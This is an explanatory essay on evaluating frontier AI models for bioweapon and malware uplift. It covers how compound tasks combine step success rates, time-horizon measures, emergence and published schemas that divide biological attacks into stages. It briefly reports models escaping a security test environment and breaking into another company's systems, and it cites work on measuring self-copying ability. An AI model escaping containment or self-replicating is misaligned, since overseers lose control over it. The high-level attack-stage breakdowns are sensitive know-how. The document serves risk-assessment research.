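# Bioweapons and malware as compound tasks in assessing the risk of frontier AI models

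## What a compound task is and why weapons and malware serve as examples

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause serious harm. Two harms that come up often in this work are biological weapons and malware attacks. A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin prepared for use against people, animals or crops. In a malware attack, an intruder uses malicious software to steal data, lock a system or wreck it. Both take planning, specialised knowledge, practical work and a lot of troubleshooting, and a person who manages most of that but not all of it may end up with nothing. This makes test results hard to interpret, because a model can outscore experts on biology questions and still leave its user far from having a weapon. Assessors want to know how much the user would still have to do.

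### The basic terms

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable models of its day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability, with no fixed threshold for size or computing power, so last year's leading chatbot drops out of the category once better ones arrive. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools, with little human intervention. For example, a plain chatbot can suggest an itinerary, but an agent can also book the flights and rebook them if the airline cancels. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent may hand part of the work to other agents.

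Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, so accidental harm does not count. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term in this sense. A burglar who takes a locksmithing course to learn how to break into houses misuses the course, even if he enrolled legitimately. Similarly, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, addresses malicious people who have legitimate access to a system. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno points out that the model need not malfunction, since it may simply obey a malicious user. The locksmithing course is also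 an example of dual use, because the same lessons serve honest locksmiths and thieves.

A wedding banquet can illustrate the remaining terms. Its stages, in order, are settling the menu, buying the food, cooking it, carrying it to the hall and serving it. A sub-skill is one ability that an examiner could test separately, such as making a sauce that does not split. A pathway is one complete sequence that leads to a specified result. There may be several, since the host can cook at home or hire a caterer. The bottleneck is the stage that most limits a particular person. For a trained chef with a tiny oven it is the cooking, while a rich host with a large kitchen may struggle most to find anyone who can cook. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is learned much better through practice than from books, such as a baker's ability to judge by touch when dough is ready. Uplift is the improvement a model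 brings over what the same person could do without it, so the fair comparison is with a host who already has cookbooks and an internet connection.

### Three tests of the definition

A compound task succeeds only if several different skills or steps succeed. The label is descriptive, and writers on the subject more often use the terms "chains", "pathways" or "steps". NIST, for instance, observes that harm to public safety often results from a completed chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them.

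Recalling one dangerous fact is not a compound task. For example, finding out which diseases lack a vaccine takes one act of recall, by the person or the model, and the answer is either right or wrong.

Writing a short script is barely a compound task. The programmer has to understand the request, write the code, run it, read the error message and fix the fault, and these steps take somewhat different abilities. But one person does all of it at one computer in one sitting, the computer usually shows where the fault is, and trying again is easy.

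A project that needs planning, materials, skilled work and recovery from errors is compound in the full sense. These abilities are often spread across several people. Mistakes may go unnoticed for a long time, and each new attempt uses time and supplies. A good plan does not make up for a lack of materials or of the skill to work with them.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) grades its scientific questions in a way roughly parallel to these cases. The questions progress from memorised facts to interpreting experimental data or working out why a procedure failed, and then to applied problems that need a solution in several steps. Even the top-grade questions end in a written answer, without anyone having to buy or handle anything or finding out in practice that the plan was wrong.

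An analyst can make any task compound by dividing it finely enough, since even recalling a fact involves reading the question. The definition therefore depends on the word "different". Two steps should be separated only where a person could well have the ability for one and lack the ability for the other. Some people can also buy their way past steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays. A buyer can thus replace several hard steps with a purchase, so how compound a task is depends partly on who attempts it and what they can buy.

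Recovery from errors should be listed separately in the definition because short tasks rarely require it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, attributed the limits of autonomous cyberattacks largely to systems issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were in the operation and failing to get past simple mistakes without human help. A test of one isolated step may not reveal these problems. What systems could do also expanded quickly. In July, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its own security tests had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

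### Splitting by stage and splitting by skill

An assessor can break a compound task into the steps that lead from the first intention to the final harm. The assessor can also ignore the order of events and list the abilities the task requires. It is easy to switch between these two methods without noticing.

The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy of biological safety tests sorts them by kind of ability and, within one category, by stage of an attack. It has separate headings for general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge and the automation of processes. Under hazardous knowledge, it lists the operational steps of an attack in order. A test of any step may also cover the tacit knowledge needed to troubleshoot, so this skill applies throughout the sequence.

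Tests usually measure skills, such as whether a model troubleshoots better than most specialists, but the worry is about stages, such as whether it could get someone past the laboratory work. A model that improves at troubleshooting may do better at several stages, so an assessor who credits the gain to only one will understate it. An assessor who finds improvement at four stages can also overstate the gain by counting four separate pieces of evidence when a single skill explains them all. A NIST table lists biological capabilities as more or less standalone tasks, with troubleshooting as one item under laboratory assistance, but NIST notes beside it that mapping capabilities along the pathway to harm may be more useful.

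### Why assessors split the task at all

Nobody can responsibly test a model's usefulness for making a biological weapon by having someone attempt the whole task with its help. NIST warns that realistic imitation of a malicious actor may be too dangerous or unethical, and that laboratory studies must follow the applicable treaties, regulations and oversight rules. Testers can do more with computer attacks. An owner can authorise an attempt to break into a real system, and testers can run an attack without hurting anyone on a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. But CSIS argues that even cyber tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks or real crises and, after the recent escapes from test environments, should not try to.

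The parts of a compound task are easier to test than the whole. Testers can ask a model hundreds of questions about one step, or have novices carry out one difficult but harmless procedure with its help. They can then try to estimate the whole from these results. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* does this for a model's ability to copy itself, by aggregating success rates on the sub-tasks that could make up the chain. Testers also test parts because it is convenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most cyber evaluations still tested isolated skills, even though fuller trials are possible in that field.

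NIST notes that weak performance on a subtask can be a strong sign that the model will do badly on the longer task that contains it. Strong performance on a subtask does not similarly show that the model will do well on the whole task, because the difficulty may lie in other subtasks. Even weak performance only predicts how the model will do on its own. A user who is already good at the step the model does badly may still complete the task with the model's help.

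Assessing the parts separately also lets an assessor see which barrier a model lowers, which a total score would hide. NIST expects models to help more readily with technical obstacles, such as working out a laboratory procedure, than with operational ones, such as obtaining specialised equipment. It adds that an actor who overcomes only the technical obstacles may be limited in the damage they can do. Knowing which obstacles a model helps with also lets an assessor judge where a safeguard would help.

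NIST acknowledges that for many tasks there is no simple way to separate what the AI system does from what the human does. The user asks the system for help, tries what it suggests, reports back and asks again. In such cases, the only directly meaningful measurement is of the two working together.

### The parts are mostly ordinary work

Without the harmful intent, most of the tasks involved in making a bioweapon or malware look like ordinary work in a laboratory or software company. NIST sorts chemical and biological capabilities into seven categories and classes five of them as dual use, including reviewing literature, planning experiments, assisting in the laboratory and automating its instruments. It labels the other two "predominantly harmful". These are turning an agent into a weapon and spreading it, and getting around biosecurity controls.

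Programming shows the same pattern. A defender has to find a weakness in a program before repairing it, and many attacks also begin with finding one. CSIS reports that after the July intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. The ability to make sense of an unfamiliar system is just as useful to an intruder. Refusing every security-related request would therefore hurt defenders, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses.

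A higher score on one part of a compound task is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. Better troubleshooting is good for vaccine research and possibly bad for biosecurity, and a test of troubleshooting cannot distinguish between the two. The danger comes from the combination of parts and from the person who combines them.

Bioweapons and malware are a useful pair of examples because both require many skills, most of them harmless in themselves. NIST notes that a single cyber operation may require persuasive writing and detailed knowledge of network protocols. A cyberattack can be carried out entirely on computers, where a model can act directly, while biological work also requires materials, equipment and someone to handle them. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much the physical steps limit the rest of the task.

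### The distance to harm

The central question is when gains on the parts amount to a significant gain on the whole, and for whom. Informed people disagree about this even for one small part. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated, as a percentage, what a model that could solve individual puzzles from security competitions would mean for an attacker trying to create malware. A harder puzzle need not imply a greater risk. One expert gave 55% for a puzzle about network tools and only 40% for another that had taken human competitors longer, reasoning that the second puzzle was more tedious than creative and that solving it would not carry over to more useful tasks.

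CSIS uses a gate and a ladder to illustrate the "for whom" half of the question. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to achieve, not how severe it is. The actor climbs towards the gate on the ladder. The actor's expertise, money, staff, materials and access already provide some rungs, and a model can add others by supplying information, writing code, drawing up plans or tracing faults. The rungs still missing represent the remaining distance to harm. They differ between actors, so the same model may change little for a novice and a great deal for a well-equipped laboratory.

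Musheno's example is a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. The models did something new, but for experts who had specially tuned software, DNA synthesis and a laboratory for the screening. A novice with the same models would have had little more than the candidate genomes.

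On this account, a skill counts as a dangerous capability if it makes it materially easier to overcome an obstacle on a plausible pathway to harm. The danger is significant if the change lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal. CSIS wants evaluators to record the harmful outcome, the actor and what they already have, the obstacle the model reduces, the resulting change in performance or required expertise, the remaining human and physical constraints, and any benefit to defence.

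The ladder picture helps frame the question, but CSIS gives no scale for the distance between its rungs, which stand for such things as an ability that researchers have demonstrated or a use that someone has seen in practice. Its definition of danger includes the actor, whom a test score alone leaves out. The ladder may mislead, though, because a climber can often stretch past one missing rung, whereas a compound task can fail if one step is missing. In the simplest model, the chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of success at each step.

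## How the parts combine into the whole

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that a task has n steps, that every one of them must succeed, and that success at one step makes success at another neither more nor less likely. Write p1, p2 and so on up to pn for the chances of success at each step. The chance of completing the whole task is then

P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

If a task has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing the whole task is about 35%. That chance rises to about 60% if each step succeeds 95% of the time, and to about 90% if each succeeds 99% of the time. A test of one step would show only the rise from 90% to 99%, which looks modest, even though the chance of completing the whole task rises from about 35% to about 90%.

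Most real tasks have steps of unequal difficulty. Suppose nine steps each have a 0.95 chance of success and the tenth has a 0.05 chance. The whole task then has about a 0.03 chance of success. Raising the weak step to 0.50 multiplies that chance by ten, to about 0.32. Making the other nine steps perfect multiplies it by only 1.6, to 0.05, because the whole task can never be more likely to succeed than its least likely step.

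The same arithmetic explains why an equal gain in test score can matter a lot in one place and hardly at all in another. Five percentage points double the chance of the whole if they take a step from 0.05 to 0.10. If they take a step from 0.90 to 0.95, the chance of the whole grows by only about 6% of its former value. (All these numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Risk models replace them with estimates from tests and experts.)

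The product is exactly right for any chain of steps, dependent or not, as long as each p is the chance of succeeding at a step after all the earlier steps have succeeded. Assessors rarely have those chances, so they need independence to justify multiplying scores from separate tests. A separate test usually gives the model correct data and a clear question, but a step in a real project starts with whatever the earlier steps produced, such as a plan with a small, unnoticed error. Multiplying the separate scores may then give too high a figure. Several other departures from the simple rule push the figure up.

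### Retries, detours and help

Retries raise the chance of completing the whole task, sometimes by a lot. If someone notices every failed step and can try it once more with the same chance of success, each step's chance rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and the ten-step task's chance rises from 0.35 to 0.90. At the bottleneck step, where each attempt has a 0.05 chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 0.40 chance that at least one works, which raises the chance of completing the whole task from 0.03 to 0.25.

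But this assumes that attempts are independent, and for AI systems they often aren't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. If the runs were independent and only task length affected the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite an earlier result of the same kind. GPT-4o completed 61% of a set of retail tasks on a single attempt, and about 25% of them on all eight of eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%.

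A model tends to have some tasks it can do and others it can't, and another attempt rarely helps with the ones it can't. If a step has a 50% success rate and attempts are independent, three attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. But if the model always solves half of such problems and never solves the other half, the chance after three attempts is still 50%.

Retries also depend on detection, since nobody repeats a step they believe went well. If the person notices only half of the failures, one retry raises a step's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.945, and the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.57, compared with 0.90 if they notice every failure. Better error detection therefore raises the chance of completing the task even if the underlying skill stays the same.

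Some evidence suggests that models have improved at responding to failure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) classified failed runs by two models. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though o1's failures came from harder tasks.

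Errors are harder to notice without an outside signal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that telling models to check their own answers only partly reduced the build-up of errors, and that taking a majority vote over parallel attempts brought marginal gains. A vote corrects errors only if the attempts go wrong in different ways.

Errors can also be correlated between steps. If ten steps again each have a 0.90 chance of success, but a single cause decides all of them, such as whether the person has understood the instructions, then either every step succeeds or every step fails. The chance of completing the whole task is therefore 0.90, rather than the 0.35 it would be if the steps were independent. When each step's success rate is held fixed, a shared cause makes failures occur together in the same attempts, so more attempts have no failures. An assessor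 who multiplies the separate scores will then underestimate the chance of overall success.

But one error can make the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, told it which words to look up, and asked it to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

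The researchers then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, even if it was a larger model. Models that had learned to reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less as such models become standard.

If any error ruins the task, it makes no difference that one error makes later ones more likely, because the first has already ruined it. This snowballing lowers the chance of success only where the user could still have recovered. It can also mislead a tester who averages accuracy over a long run, because the average includes steps the model took after it had gone wrong. Multiplying that average across the steps would understate the chance of a run with no errors.

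Alternative routes also raise the overall chance of success. If two independent routes each have a 0.35 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.58, so an assessor who considers only one route will underestimate the overall chance. But if both routes depend on the same step, and that step has a 0.05 chance of success, their combined chance cannot exceed 0.05, so extra routes help most when they avoid the bottleneck.

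In these examples, the largest change comes from a person who supplies the missing step. If a model succeeds at nine steps with probability 0.95 and at the tenth with probability 0.05, a colleague who does the tenth at 0.95 raises the chance of completing the whole task from 0.03 to 0.60. But the colleague has to recognise which step needs a human, and passing work back and forth is itself a step that can fail. If the handover works nine times in ten, the chance falls to 0.54. A colleague who is weak at the same step as the model adds almost nothing, however good they are at the rest.

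### Time horizons and the risk of failing along the way

If long tasks are chains of steps, a model should do worse as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, based its best-known measure, the time horizon, on this decline. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second choices to 30-hour projects. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and ran each AI system about eight times on each task. They then fitted a curve for each system relating its success rate to the time a human needs. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the success rate on its curve is 50%.

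The 2025 model o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a human that long. The horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR kept adding new systems to its chart until May 2026. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds four times in five, was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

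Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of fatal failure in every minute of human working time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. The 50% horizon is then a half-life. If it is h minutes, the chance of completing a task of t minutes is

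S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the product rule applied to very small steps, so the chance of completing an hour of work is the same whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or about a third, and that the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

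Sinha and colleagues give a version that counts steps instead of minutes. If each step succeeds with chance p and no error can be repaired, the longest chain a model completes half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 7 steps for p = 0.90, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the chain ten times longer.

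Ord took the good fit as tentative evidence that long tasks consist of steps that must all succeed, and that AI agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. If so, the product rule describes how agents actually fail, but later evidence does not establish this explanation.

A constant hazard fit the human data poorly from the start. In METR's data, humans completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or perhaps the curve combines results from people of different ability.

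In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard rate for AI agents too. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a reanalysis that used the more flexible Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is lower if the hazard falls over time. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and were near 0.37 for humans. Ord took this to mean that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next minute.

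The choice of curve makes a large practical difference. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed at an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time with a constant hazard, but about 9% of the time with k at 0.6. That difference matters a great deal to someone who can make many attempts and needs only one success, and it can't be determined from the 50% horizon alone. Ord also reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's own curve, and the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

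Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that even a perfectly measured curve could not support Ord's newer reading. A horizon curve compares tasks of different lengths and never follows one task from beginning to end. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can therefore look like a falling hazard, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The agent loses 28% of its successes as task length rises from almost zero to 10 minutes, but only 9% of its remaining successes as length rises from 50 minutes to 60. The hazard is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with length because nearly all the remaining successes at longer lengths come from the easier kind of task.

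Zhao proves that, if the curve falls gently enough, it is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs can distinguish the three cases under certain assumptions. If the hazard is constant within every task, two successes in two runs of a one-hour task are as likely, on average, as one success in one run of a two-hour task. If double successes on one-hour tasks are more common than single successes on two-hour tasks, the hazard rises as the task goes on.

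Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In an older release, the results for all five leading models counted against a constant or falling hazard. In a newer release, the same was true of three of the five leading models that allowed the comparison. A further check used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers, and there the results did not count against a constant or falling hazard for any of the ten models.

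The test depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result could mean either that errors pile up during a task or that the difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths to tell which.

The time a task takes a human may be a poor measure of how many steps it involves. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty grows with length, they found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

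Khanal and colleagues tested the product rule more directly by running ten openly available models on 396 tasks, grouped into four classes by length. The average success rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60% and then 51%, but was 52% on the longest. They conclude that success falls faster than the product rule predicts, and they attribute this to correlated errors, because an agent that has become confused tends to stay confused. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to four short ones, the rule predicts that it would succeed on 33% of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22%.

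The rest of the table gives less support to this conclusion. Under the same assumption of four short tasks to one long one, eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than the product rule predicts. Correlation is also a doubtful explanation where a model did worse, because a shared cause raises the chance of succeeding at every step when each step's success rate is fixed.

Another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation, that longer tasks were harder from the start. The model GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and in 25% on the longest. The time a task would take a person also did not track the number of steps an agent needed. Document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only 4 to 8 actions from an agent, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25.

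The product rule is therefore more reliable as arithmetic than as a theory of how agents fail. It correctly shows that a chain of steps is fragile and that the step most likely to fail has the largest effect on the overall chance of success. But it does not let an assessor calculate the chance of success at another long project from a time horizon measured on software tasks, especially if that project has physical steps.

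### Whether a compound ability appears suddenly

The product rule also implies that if many skills improve together, the whole may stay near zero for a long while and then rise quickly. Researchers had observed such jumps before they agreed on an explanation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. This worried people who test for dangerous abilities, since finding no such ability in one model might be little evidence that the next would lack it too.

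Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, attribute part of the suddenness to multiplication. A short formula captures the idea. Let p be the chance that a model acquires a given skill in one round of training. After t rounds it has that skill with chance 1 − (1 − p)^t. If a task needs n such skills and the model acquires them independently, the chance that it has them all is

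P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, the figures are as follows.

| Rounds of training (t) | Chance of having one given skill | Chance of having all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
| 40 | 99% | 86% |

The single skill makes most of its progress in the first ten rounds, while the whole hardly improves. Between rounds 10 and 40, the single skill gains 34 points and the whole gains 85, although no skill changes in an unusual way during that period.

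Okawa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in an image generator they trained on simple shapes. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. They trained the model on some of the combinations and then asked it for others, such as a small blue triangle when it had seen only small circles and red triangles. The model learned to produce the new combinations late and rather abruptly, after it had made progress on shape, colour and size separately.

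Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. The researchers defined accuracy as the product of three probabilities, one each for the right shape, colour and size, so a low value for any one of them pulls the score down. This is reasonable, since a red triangle is a wrong answer to a request for a blue one, but it means the experiment found multiplication in a setting the researchers had built to be multiplicative. They warn against applying their observations directly to large modern models, and neither the formula nor a generator of coloured shapes provides evidence about weapons.

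*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) concludes that a language model's competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as its competence at single skills, which at first seems to contradict the table. In the theory, understanding a piece of text requires a few skills drawn at random from a very long list. The paper derives its conclusion from the observation that a model's prediction errors shrink steadily as the model and its training data grow.

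The two results differ because they measure different things. Arora and Goyal define competence at a combination of skills as the share of multiple-choice questions a model answers correctly about texts that draw on all of those skills. Unlike a task with four steps, a text that draws on four skills does not give the model four separate chances to fail. The theory is about understanding written language, and it assumes that such questions capture what a model has misunderstood. It offers little guidance about a project that someone has to carry out step by step.

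Arora and Goyal also argue that a model can combine skills in ways that don't appear in its training data. With tens of thousands of skills, there are far more possible sets of four than any collection of training text could contain, so a model that can handle even a tenth of them must handle many it has never seen. An assessor should therefore not assume that a model lacks a combination just because nobody has written it down. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence", because performance on most tasks improves gradually rather than suddenly as models grow.

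In the most influential answer, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer and a model earns a point only if all five digits are right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. A tester who gave credit for each correct digit would have seen steady improvement.

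Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic with the GPT-3 family of models. When they measured how far an answer was from the correct one, instead of whether it matched exactly, the abrupt rise became smooth. They also surveyed a large collection of published tests and found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. In image models, they deliberately produced apparent emergence by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

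This explains much about the jumps, but it does not show that every jump is an artefact or that jumps are harmless. Testers can largely choose whether to score an arithmetic test by partial credit or exact match. For a compound task, circumstances often require the stricter score because partial success may be useless, just as nine tenths of a bridge is useless to someone who needs to cross a river. If the harm occurs only when the last step succeeds, the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm, and it can rise sharply while every component improves smoothly.

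A bottleneck can make the change look even more abrupt. If nine steps improve from a 0.50 chance of success to 0.95 while the tenth stays at 0.05, the chance of completing the full task rises from about 0.01% to 3%. A tester who runs the full task twenty times would probably miss this three-hundredfold gain. If the tenth step then improves from 0.05 to 0.95, the chance reaches 60%. Much of the total improvement came from the earlier gains, but they were hard to detect in full-task results until the tenth step improved.

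### What partial credit can warn of

Partial credit can reveal some of this hidden progress. Khanal and colleagues divided each of their tasks into three to six weighted parts. In one software task, for example, finding the cause of a fault earned 0.25, writing a working repair 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the final tests 0.20. On long tasks, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.55 on average, although it completed only 39% of them. Testers can likewise score simulated cyberattacks by how far the model got.

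But a single partial score can hide the bottleneck. Suppose a tester scores ten steps separately and gives each a tenth of the marks. A model with nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 averages 0.86, the same as a model with all ten steps at 0.86. Yet the first has a 3% chance of completing the whole task, and the second has a 22% chance. For the first model, the tester should watch the weak step closely, since a better model or a capable user could remove that obstacle all at once. For the second, small gains on every step would matter more.

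It is therefore more useful to report how often the model succeeds at each step when it starts from the real output of the step before. This also makes rare success easier to study. If a model completes a task once in ten thousand attempts, measuring that rate properly would take tens of thousands of full runs, while a hundred runs of each step might give a fair idea of which steps the model fails most often. The product of the step scores is still an estimate, and it can be badly wrong if the steps depend on each other. Its more modest use is as a warning that shows how many obstacles remain and whether they are shrinking.

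## The stages and barriers of a biological weapons effort

Assessors who score a biological weapons effort step by step need a list of its steps. Researchers have published several lists, each for a different purpose, and the choice of list can make a model look more or less worrying.

### Three ways to divide the work

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) has one of the shortest lists of stages, with five: ideation (deciding what to attempt), acquisition (obtaining the materials), magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. Biosecurity specialists wrote one research task for each stage, and OpenAI gave the tasks to people with and without GPT-4 to see whether the model improved their written answers.

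The marking scheme reflected how compound tasks fail, because anyone who missed a preliminary step got no points for the more advanced steps after it. But each of the five tasks concerned a different agent and process, as a precaution against spreading hazardous information. Nobody followed one pathway from start to finish, so the trial could not show whether people who did well at separate stages could combine them. The list also omits recruiting and managing people, and staying hidden. OpenAI notes that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that the trial did not test whether anyone could physically make one.

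*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) starts instead from the obstacles that stop people today. The report considers only attempts by "lone wolves" to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. It defines lone wolves as one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. It identifies three barriers and names each after the kind of AI help that might lower it. "Virus Discovery" would help someone identify a virus capable of causing an epidemic. An "AI Lab Coach" would teach laboratory skills and help when experiments fail. An "AI Ops Coach" would help plan the operation, including how to obtain materials without attracting attention.

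The discovery and laboratory barriers are the two most likely to stop a lone attacker. Righetti rates both as hard, with only medium agreement among experts and limited evidence. Righetti rates the operational barrier as medium difficulty, with high agreement and somewhat better evidence.

Righetti built this list to turn test results into an estimate of risk, and deliberately kept it narrow. Lone attackers are among the least able today, so AI could increase their abilities the most. Righetti's report leaves out states, larger groups, bacterial weapons and the theft of an existing agent. It even leaves out Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

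Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single barrier would block every attempt, and that removing one would not make every attempt succeed. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attempt gets through only if the holes line up. This is close to the product rule, under which two barriers that each let through 10% of attempts together let through 1%. If AI help raises each figure to 30%, 9% get past both, so a threefold increase at each barrier becomes a ninefold increase overall.

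The most detailed list comes from Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*. They wanted test questions that an evaluator could trace to particular parts of an attack. With the help of ten biosecurity experts, they divided an attack with bacteria into nine categories, which they split into 27 elements and then into 117 tasks. Experts and non-experts then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while working on those tasks, and the researchers kept 1,361.

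The categories begin earlier than OpenAI's stages, with the decision to seek a biological weapon and the choice of a target. They also include secrecy, which applies throughout. Acquisition and production account for 44 of the 117 tasks and secrecy for 13. The experts marked each task as essential or merely helpful, and as technical, operational or both. The researchers withheld the full list of tasks because it could serve as a blueprint.

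Ackerman and colleagues call the result a "schema" rather than the usual "chain" because the work often returns to earlier steps and can follow different routes. A failed test, for example, may lead someone to revisit an earlier decision. An assessor who multiplies the chances of success in the nine categories would miss both the repeated steps and the alternative routes.

The framework does not yet cover viruses, specialised design tools, automated laboratories or AI agents. The researchers also asked their experts to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism, and they set aside general questions, such as how to communicate covertly. This keeps the test focused on biology, but it leaves out a model's help with general planning, even if that help would benefit an attacker. The schema also lists acquiring knowledge and expertise as an element but gives it no tasks, even though some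 scholars consider it the main barrier to the whole effort.

### What kind of barrier each stage poses

The stages differ in how much a written answer could help. Roughly, they compare as follows.

| Stage | Main kinds of barrier | Could text advice lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Knowledge | Yes, though books and the internet already do |
| Acquisition | Materials, secrecy | Partly; advice can improve a plan but supplies no materials |
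| Magnification | Hands-on skill, materials | Partly; experts dispute how far |
| Formulation | Hands-on skill, specialist knowledge | Partly; experts dispute how far |
| Release | Organisation, secrecy | Partly, through planning |
| All stages | Organisation, secrecy | Partly; advice cannot supply trust or discipline within a group |

How much AI helps depends on the actor. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and that physical work still holds them back. Organised groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. Laboratory insiders already have authorised access, so safeguards in the model matter less for them. States may gain little compared with what they can already do, but because they have specialists and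 advanced facilities, even a small gain may matter a great deal.

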